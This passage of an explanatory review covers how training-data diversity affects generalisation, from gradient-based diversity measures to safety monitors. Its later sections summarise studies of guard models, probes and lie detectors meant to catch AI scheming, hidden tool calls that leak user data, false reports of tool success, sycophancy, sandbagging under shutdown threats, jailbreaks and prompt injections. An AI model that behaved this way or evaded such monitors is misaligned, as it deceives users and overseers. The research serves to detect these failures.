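| Average distance between embeddings | 0.806 | 0.751 |
| Entropy of the skills each problem needs | – | 0.812 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.664 | 0.736 |
| Average perplexity | 0.597 | −0.631 |

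G-Vendi did better than the embedding and skills measures, even though the embeddings came from a model 14 times larger than the proxy and the skills measure used GPT-4 to list skills. High perplexity went with better performance on one task and worse performance on the other.

The table's caption gives the size of the training sets as 100,000, which can be true only for mathematics, since the inference sets had at most 50,000 examples. The discrepancy matters because both the score and the performance rise with size, so a correlation across sets of different sizes would come partly from size. This is not a concern for mathematics, because the correlation was 0.898 among the sets of 10,000.

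The 300 subsets cover five combinations of task and size, so each correlation is based on about 60 subsets. With 60 independent subsets, a correlation of 0.893 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94, which includes the 0.841 for embeddings. G-Vendi's lead is therefore clearer on mathematics than on inference. The subsets are also not fully independent, since a mixture shares examples with the subsets it came from. Many of the least diverse subsets consist of near-copies of a few examples, and part of the correlation may come from the harm this repetition does to training.

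A diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000 on the unseen benchmarks. On new problems from GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the starting examples, size mattered more and the link with diversity was weaker. The Spearman correlation for G-Vendi there appears to be 0.780. Among the sets of 100,000, a G-Vendi score below about 40 hurt in-distribution performance, but raising the score above that level did not reliably help. This pattern would be expected if diversity mainly helps a model handle unfamiliar problems.

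GSM-IC, one of the seven unseen benchmarks for mathematics, is fairly close to the training data because it consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant information added.

The correlation with performance also depends on the proxy model. On the mathematics sets of 10,000, it was 0.909 when Jung and colleagues took gradients from an instruction-tuned Llama model, but 0.772 when they used the base version of the Qwen proxy, which was not trained to follow instructions. The lower correlation is about the same as that of the embeddings on the larger sets.

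### Many kinds of problem or many personas

Scores from gradients and from embeddings usually rose together in these experiments. To separate them, Jung and colleagues generated two mathematics datasets of 100,000 problems each, by giving the language model example problems along with a persona to write for. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and only 100 personas. DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so it had many topics and phrasings but few kinds of reasoning. The researchers trained models on subsets of each, and averaged over five runs:

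| Training set | Examples | Relative performance (%) | G-Vendi | Vendi score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

At both sizes, the better training set scored higher on G-Vendi and lower on the embedding measure, though at 50,000 the two embedding scores are within one standard deviation of each other. This is a single comparison, and the datasets differ in more than diversity. DiverseReason had a hundred times as many example problems from GSM8K and MATH, so it was also more likely to contain something close to any given test question.

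The same table shows that G-Vendi scores are not comparable across sets of different sizes. DiversePersona with 50,000 examples has a higher score than DiverseReason with 10,000 (87.9 against 63.2), but its performance is 12.7 points lower.

Jung and colleagues also used gradients to create data. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, clusters existing examples by gradient, generates new ones and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled clusters. Mathematics performance stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 examples with ordinary generation or generation with personas, while a model trained on a million examples from Prismatic Synthesis did better. The million examples were also filtered to keep only answers on which several attempts agreed, so better quality could explain some of the gain.

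### Benchmarks that disagree

Jung and colleagues state that the correlation appears only when quality is controlled, and that G-Vendi cannot compare two datasets from unrelated sources. This rules out choosing between existing datasets, the most common use a developer would have for it. Each pool in the experiment had one generator and one prompt, so a higher score never came with worse answers or a different labelling rule. The experiment has nothing comparable to the pooled hospital data, where new sources brought both variety and new shortcuts.

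Averaging the benchmarks also hides information. If the reference model scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, a model that scores 81% and 10% has a relative performance of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. A model that scores 54% and 16% also gets 0.7, though the two would suit very different users.

The paper's own results for inference classifiers follow a similar pattern. DeBERTa averaged 65.7% over eight benchmarks when trained on WANLI, which has 103,000 examples, and 66.2% when trained on WANLI plus two other large datasets, 943,000 examples in all. Although the average changed little, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on HANS, which tests whether classifiers rely on shared words, and by 5.8 on WNLI, which tests what a pronoun refers to. It rose by 6.6 points on ConTRoL, which has longer texts. Training on 515,000 examples from Prismatic Synthesis gave better results than either set on all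 eight benchmarks, with an average of 74.3%.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this kind of disagreement directly. They fine-tuned seven language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one inference dataset and tested them on seven others. They dropped the neutral label, so guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions:

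| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ten genres of speech and writing) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE (general) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS (misleading shared words) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) | 49.7% | 69.6% |
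| Average | 63.9% | 70.2% |

OLMo2 scores about 6 points higher on average, but a developer who chose it for science questions would lose 16 points. A good score on MNLI also doesn't guarantee a good score on PAWS, where OPT did no better than guessing.

Better models tend to score higher on every test set, which makes results look more consistent across test sets than they are. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with a version of effective robustness, a measure Taori and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, fitted the baseline curve to those results instead of to other models, and measured how deviations from the curve correlated between pairs of test sets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither model size nor the choice of training data produced a stable pattern.

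HANS, WNLI and ANLI are also among the seven inference benchmarks that Jung and colleagues averaged. The two studies are hard to combine because Boglioni and colleagues varied the model and the stage of training, while Jung and colleagues varied the training set. Diverse gradients may still help on all seven benchmarks, but checking this would require computing the correlation for each benchmark separately.

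### The Task2Vec diversity coefficient

G-Vendi was not the first diversity measure to use a model's gradients. Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, adapted one from image tasks to text. It represents a whole batch of texts by a list called a Task2Vec embedding. To compute the list, they fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, on the batch. They then square the gradient of the log-probability for each word the model predicts and average the squares for every weight. A large number means that the weight matters for predicting this kind of text. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the lists of two random batches:

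div(D) = average of d(f₁, f₂) over pairs of batches from D.

Squaring discards the sign of each gradient, so two batches that push a weight in opposite directions look alike. The coefficient is also an average pairwise distance, the kind of measure that did badly when Su and colleagues tested orderings of Wikipedia datasets.

Maximising diversity by this measure would produce a training set of gibberish. As an upper reference point, Miranda and colleagues made a dataset of words and word fragments chosen uniformly at random, which scored 0.404. The most varied real corpus in the comparison, a collection of web pages, scored 0.250.

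To link the coefficient to performance, Miranda and colleagues trained 44 language models from scratch, ranging from 51 million to 7 billion weights, on patents (coefficient 0.158), biomedical abstracts (0.168) or an equal mixture of the two (0.195). Within each comparison, the models trained on the same amount of text. On two collections of web text, the loss fell as the coefficient rose, with an average R² of about 0.79 on one and 0.82 on the other.

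Each of these R² values comes from a line through three points, one per training set. A line through three points of noise has an R² of 0.5 on average, and three unrelated numbers fall into the right order one time in six. Repeating the comparison with other model sizes makes the result for these three corpora more certain but adds no new corpora. The mixture may have done best because it was more varied, or because web text resembles the mixture more than either of its components. Miranda and colleagues call the experiment causal because they chose the training sets themselves, but changing the corpus changes much more than its diversity.

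In *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (January 2025), Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda tested the coefficient on image classifiers. They trained the same network in five ways on each of twelve collections, including photographs of aircraft, flowers and birds. One way was ordinary pre-training, and the other four were versions of MAML, a method for finding starting weights that adapt to a new task in a few steps. The R² between diversity and test accuracy was 0.15 for ordinary pre-training, 0.15 and 0.17 for the simpler versions of MAML, and 0.40 and 0.42 for the full versions. If each collection supplies one point, only the last two are statistically significant at the 5% level.

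Selva and colleagues did not control for the number of training images. They suggest that the R² would probably be larger with that control, but a smaller one is just as plausible if the more varied collections were also bigger. If each network was tested on its own collection's test set, as seems likely, accuracy also reflects how easy the collection is. Calderon and colleagues found the same confusion between difficulty and mismatch in source drops.

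### Retests in 2026

Other researchers have begun to use G-Vendi. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare the diversity of samples of up to 300 generated texts. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with a new pool of data and new unseen benchmarks, though some recent studies test parts of the claim.

The closest study is *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* by Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), who noticed that Jung and colleagues had never tried to maximise the Vendi score. Jung and colleagues had sampled evenly from clusters to get high diversity, which left the highest possible scores untested. Bilmes and colleagues built subsets by adding one example at a time, always choosing one that raised the score by the most or nearly the most. Their method is about 35,000 times faster than recomputing the score at each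 step. They applied it to a network's last-layer gradients for ImageNet photographs, and built subsets with scores from very low to very high. They then trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on each subset for the same number of steps and tested it on ImageNet's standard test images.

For subsets with a tenth of the images, accuracy first rose with the Vendi score and then fell. The falling part consisted of subsets that the researchers had made by maximising either the Vendi score or another measure, facility location. Facility location predicted accuracy much better over the whole range, although it used the same gradients. In its standard form, it adds up how well the subset S covers the pool:

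FL(S) = sum over every item i in the pool of its highest similarity to any item in S.

An invented pool has four pictures of cats, four of dogs, one blank frame and one corrupted file. Pictures of the same kind have similarity 1 and all others 0. One cat and one dog together have a Vendi score of 2, and their facility location is 8 because they cover eight of the ten items. The blank frame and the corrupted file also have a Vendi score of 2, but their facility location is only 2. Maximising the Vendi score can therefore fill a training set with outliers, which may be why accuracy fell.

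Facility location measures closeness to the pool as well as variety. In this experiment the pool and the test images came from the same source, so a subset that covered the pool also covered the test images. We can infer little from this result about new conditions, where the pool may represent the test images poorly. It does not refute the OOD claim of Jung and colleagues, who also found a weaker link in-distribution. But it does show that a correlation over a moderate range of scores cannot justify pushing the score as high as possible. Bilmes and colleagues also found that the Vendi score mostly reflected subset size when they compared subsets of 5%, 10% and 20% of ImageNet, although some of the 5% subsets gave better classifiers than some of the 20% ones.

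Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, support the premise that a training set's value depends on how its examples combine. They built groups of synthetic examples with nearly equal average value when scored one at a time, but drew each group from between 1 and 20 topic clusters. They then measured each group's value as the change in a model's loss on 128 reference examples after training on the group, and these values differed widely. In one test on reasoning, mathematics and coding, models trained on groups of 128 examples with the best group values averaged 35.2%, compared with 33.5% for groups chosen by the average value of their examples and 34.2% for groups chosen at random. This method needs reference examples that represent the target, while G-Vendi was designed to work without them.

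*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation between diversity and performance for Llama-3.2-1B, the model Jung and colleagues used for mathematics, after fine-tuning on synthetic versions of GSM8K. The paper measures diversity with embeddings and a reference dataset, so its result supports the general idea that varied synthetic data helps, but not the use of gradients to measure diversity.

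The largest test of G-Vendi itself comes from Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*. One of them, Yejin Choi, is also an author of the original paper, so the test is not fully independent. They maximised the score directly on two collections of web text, DCLM and FineWeb, by giving each document a weight, adjusting the weights to raise the score, and keeping the documents with the largest weights. On DCLM, 500,000 random documents had a G-Vendi score of 315, and the optimised selection had about 800, not far from the ceiling of 1,024. They then trained language models with a billion weights on 100 billion words and word fragments from each selection, and tested them on ten benchmarks:

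| Choice of training documents | DCLM, average accuracy | FineWeb, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Most diverse | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Highest quality | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Diversity and quality together | 54.0% | 46.5% |

The large rise in diversity brought gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of this size could be due to chance in training. On FineWeb, the diverse selection beat the random one on five benchmarks, lost on four and tied on one. It gained 6.9 points on common-sense questions and lost 6.6 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The combined selection did better, gaining 1.5 and 1.4 points over random documents, even though its average quality on DCLM was lower than that of the documents chosen for quality alone (2.95 against 3.18).

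## Adding datasets to safety classifiers

Jung and colleagues chose training data for tasks they knew in advance. A guard model, which labels conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe, also has to catch failures its developers never thought of. Training it on more kinds of bad behaviour will help with a new kind only if the new kind has something in common with the old ones.

Existing guard models are poorly suited to testing this because they were trained on huge safety datasets, so a known failure may not be OOD for them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Its 85,164 conversations start from prompts in HH-RLHF, the crowdworker collection that Suh and Chang also used. They had a language model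 write replies at different levels of harm, then used a second model's ratings to divide the replies into safe and unsafe.

### Seven failures missing from the training set

The benchmark, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), covers seven types of failure:

- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for example in code, and the assistant answers it.
- Missing tools: the assistant tells the user that a function call worked when it failed, or when the function does not exist.
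- Hidden tool calls: the assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with security holes.
- Scheming: the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without getting caught.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

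For each guard model, Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. They then measured recall, the share of misaligned conversations above that threshold. The false positive rate has to be low because most real conversations are harmless. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is misaligned, a guard model with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises about 20 false alarms for every misaligned conversation it catches.

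A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Its recall on the new kinds was 82.7% for controlling, 49.9% for sycophancy, 46.3% for jailbreaks and 37.1% for scheming. It caught 2.8% of hidden tool calls, 0.6% of missing tools and none of the insecure code. Its average recall over these seven new types was 31.3%. Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

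The score for controlling may be high because the training set contained examples of it. When a language model checked the training set for each type of failure, it matched 7.8% of the conversations to the description of controlling, more than for any other type. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to errors by the checking model, but any real examples would make this test easier.

### Six separate models or one model with six extra datasets

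To test whether more variety helps, the researchers added some of the test sets to the training data. They first trained seven guard models, each on the narrow set plus one of the seven failure types. This improved recall on some of the other types, but often because the added type was similar to them. With Gemma 2 9B, adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, while no other single addition raised it above 2.4%.

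They therefore compared two ways of using the six extra datasets for each held-out type. The "union" uses six models, each trained on one other type, and counts a conversation as caught if any of them flags it. The "all-but-one" model trains on all six extra datasets together. Suppose half the scheming conversations resemble jailbreaks and the other half resemble flattery. The union can catch both halves, using a different model for each, and the all-but-one model can also catch both. Both methods benefit from resemblance between datasets, so if the all-but-one model catches more, training on the datasets together has helped.

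Feng and colleagues ran this experiment on six models, three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. The table averages their published recalls over the six and counts the models for which all-but-one beat the union:

| Held-out type | Narrow set only | Union of six models | One model, six extra datasets | Wins for the single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 29% | 59% | 76% | 6 of 6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 1% | 13% | 21% | 4 of 6 |
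| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4 of 6, one tie |
| Sycophancy | 46% | 56% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Missing tools | 0% | 21% | 16% | 2 of 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 32% | 52% | 47% | 1 of 6 |
| Controlling | 77% | 87% | 79% | 0 of 6 |

Training a single model on all the data together improved results on scheming in every comparison, by 5 to 34 points. Results for the other types were mixed or negative, and across all 42 comparisons the single model did better in 19 and worse in 22. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone.

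However, the comparison favours the union. Each of its six models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model may flag only 1%. This matters because doubling the allowance from 1% to 2% raised the 9B guard model's reported average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%. Some of the small losses in the table may therefore not be real, and the gain on scheming is probably understated.

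The gain on scheming may also come partly from the amount of data. When scheming was the held-out type, the single model trained on 9,229 extra conversations, while no model in the union trained on more than 2,203 extra conversations. The extra datasets also contain only misaligned conversations, so a guard model could learn to flag every conversation with a function call, much as the mammography classifier could learn that every outside image was abnormal. The safe conversations used to set the threshold start from HH-RLHF prompts, which presumably involve few function calls, so they would not reveal this shortcut.

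### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues also tried a method that needs no examples of new failures. It adds to the guard model's score a measure of how far a conversation is from the safe training data. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the guard model's activations for the conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of its activations for safe training conversations. Another is perplexity under a language model trained on safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, adding both raised average recall on the seven new types from 31.3% to 39.2%. The all-but-one models averaged 51.8%, but they had training examples of related failures.

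Adding the Mahalanobis distance to a guard model causes false alarms on unusual but harmless conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the distance flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used for the distance cut this to 7.6% without changing average recall on misaligned conversations. A little variety in the safe data was therefore enough to prevent most of these false alarms, at least for a single foreign language that the researchers knew to include.

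### Malicious prompts from a dataset left out of training

*When Benchmarks Lie* trains classifiers on much more varied data to detect malicious prompts. These include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as emails. The study pools 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total and trains a linear probe on a language model's activations. It compares ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, with holding out one dataset at a time for testing.

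With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The probes did worse on an unseen dataset even after training on more than a dozen others. The study did not vary the number of training datasets, so it does not show how much worse the probes would have done with fewer.

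Part of the gap may come from how the study calculates AUROC. It ranks all the held-out prompts together, although a different classifier scored each dataset. If one classifier tends to give higher scores, its harmless prompts can rank above another classifier's malicious ones, even when both separate their own prompts well.

Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem. On six datasets, the study compares a probe trained on prompts from the same source with one that was not. The difference in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. It approximates a target drop, although the two accuracies were measured on different samples of each dataset. On one dataset, both probes did rather badly, at 80.2% and 77.7%, so those prompts are hard to classify even for a probe trained on that source.

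The probes had an easy shortcut available. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. A classifier could identify the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. To see whether the probes used such information, the study broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to give each concept its own feature. It then measured how well each feature's weight w survives when dataset i is missing from the training data:

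retention = the lowest value of w₍without i₎ / w₍all₎ over all datasets i.

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma. Other cut-offs give between 14% and 56% on Llama.

These shortcuts alone do not explain the gap. Removing the 14 shortcuts that the study found on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, failed to close the gap. Removing those directions lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, raising it by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails but lowering it by 34.4 on a dataset of attacks on agents. Some of the information that identifies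 a dataset therefore also helps to identify an attack.

### Lie detectors trained on half the lies

The truth probes of Ying and colleagues transferred poorly from factual statements to sycophantic lies, and artificial training data is one suspected cause of such failures. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used lies that models told under pressure. They asked a model a question neutrally, then asked again with a reason to lie, such as a threat to shut it down if it played chess too well. They counted an answer that contradicted the first one as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 removed doubtful cases. The study's 12 settings also included models giving unfaithful explanations of their own reasoning and agreeing with a user's mistakes.

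They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples from half the types of lie. AUROC on new examples of those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, with most of the gain coming from the first 400 examples. On the other types, AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on a single type also failed to generalise, and combining several types did not help.

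When detectors transferred, the training and test settings were similar. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures out of text characters did well on models deliberately playing bad chess. In both settings, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did, which supports the idea that training data's closeness to the test setting matters more than its variety.

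Some of the failure may come from the labels. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, and 46% in the setting where models judged their own earlier statements. A model that plays a company spokesman may also be following a role rather than lying in the usual sense. A detector can still score well on familiar types by learning how each setting labels its examples, but those labeling patterns do not transfer to new types.

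### The prompts mattered more than the facts

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares several kinds of variety in one experiment. Each training example for its probes is a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, which the researchers present as the model's reply. The system prompt before it tells the model to be either honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which prompt came first. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of prompts, sets of facts, layers, and choices of which words to read. They then split the variation in the probes' AUROC between these factors:

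| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Words read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The results therefore depended heavily on how the prompts described deception and little on the subject of the facts. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The 12 sets of facts were all short statements, whereas the prompts ranged from "white lie" to "backstab" and included control pairs that had nothing to do with deception. A wider choice of training texts would probably have explained more of the variation.

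The study then tested the probes on ten datasets of more realistic deception. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is too optimistic because the researchers picked each winner from 23 candidates using the same test data. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can choose a suitable prompt. Even well-matched prompts performed much worse than training on the test datasets themselves, which gave scores of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

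### Adding agents or adding benchmarks

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) separated two kinds of variety in records of AI agents at work. Its classifier predicts whether an agent completed its task, not whether it acted safely, but a safety monitor also has to deal with new agents and new kinds of work. The records came from three language models working as agents on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. For each new task, the classifier receives four successful and four failed runs and judges other runs by which group they are closer to.

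Classifiers trained on runs from one model had an average AUROC of 0.795 on runs from another. Training on two models raised the average on the third to 0.835, while classifiers trained on the target model alone reached about 0.86. As with the motor speeds, some of the gain comes from not depending on a single bad source. Training on two models raised AUROC by about 0.04 over the single-model average, but by only about 0.03 over the better of the two single-model classifiers for each target.

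Gill and colleagues credit the whole gain to variety among models, because every model worked on the same tasks. However, for each model they kept only tasks with at least eight successes and eight failures. On the function-calling benchmark, this left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding DeepSeek's runs to GPT-5-mini's therefore added at least 57 tasks as well as a second model. It also added runs, although they kept the number of training steps the same.

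Adding benchmarks hardly helped:

| Tested on | Trained on one other benchmark (average) | Trained on both others | Untrained network | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.780 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.923 |
| Function calling | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.618 | 0.623 | 0.678 | 0.793 |

A network with random weights did better on an unseen benchmark than one trained on the other two benchmarks. The random network can do reasonably well because it still receives the eight labelled runs and compares embeddings that already contain useful information. Training on the other benchmarks seems to have removed some of that information.

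The two results are compatible if the similarity between datasets matters. Two agents in the same customer service benchmark use the same tools and follow the same rules, so a classifier learns from the second agent's data which differences to ignore. A medical benchmark has different tools and a different standard of success, so the signs of success a classifier learns from it may not apply elsewhere. Developers of safety classifiers would need to know which case a new dataset resembles. The MOOD results suggest that scheming was closer to the first case and insecure code to the second.

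### A million labels of the same kind

A developer could also label more examples of the failures already in the training set. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how much this reduces error. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each, on subjects such as false statements, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the few words that decide the label, which removes many shortcuts. They trained probes on 20 language models and measured the error as 1 − AUROC.

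For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, the error followed

error = E + (0.5 − E) · B / (B + D√N), with E = A · N^(−α).

The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards a floor E that depends only on the size of the model. For the Qwen2.5 models on false statements, Wu and Wei estimated A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. These values give the following AUROCs:

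| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The first 10,000 labels improve the smaller model far more than the next 990,000. The larger model has a lower floor and needs fewer labels to get close to it. The same functional form, with different constants, also fitted the other five tasks and four other model families, though less closely on some tasks.

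The formula has no term for variety, and the test sets were built the same way as the training data. For false statements and sycophancy, Wu and Wei held out whole relations, such as who is married to whom, so those tests included some new material. None of the tests contained a new type of failure. The guard models of Feng and colleagues had much lower recall on new types of failure than on familiar ones. Going from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised recall from 86.6% to 92.6% on familiar unsafe conversations and from 14.4% to 42.0% on scheming, but recall on insecure code was 0.0% at both sizes.
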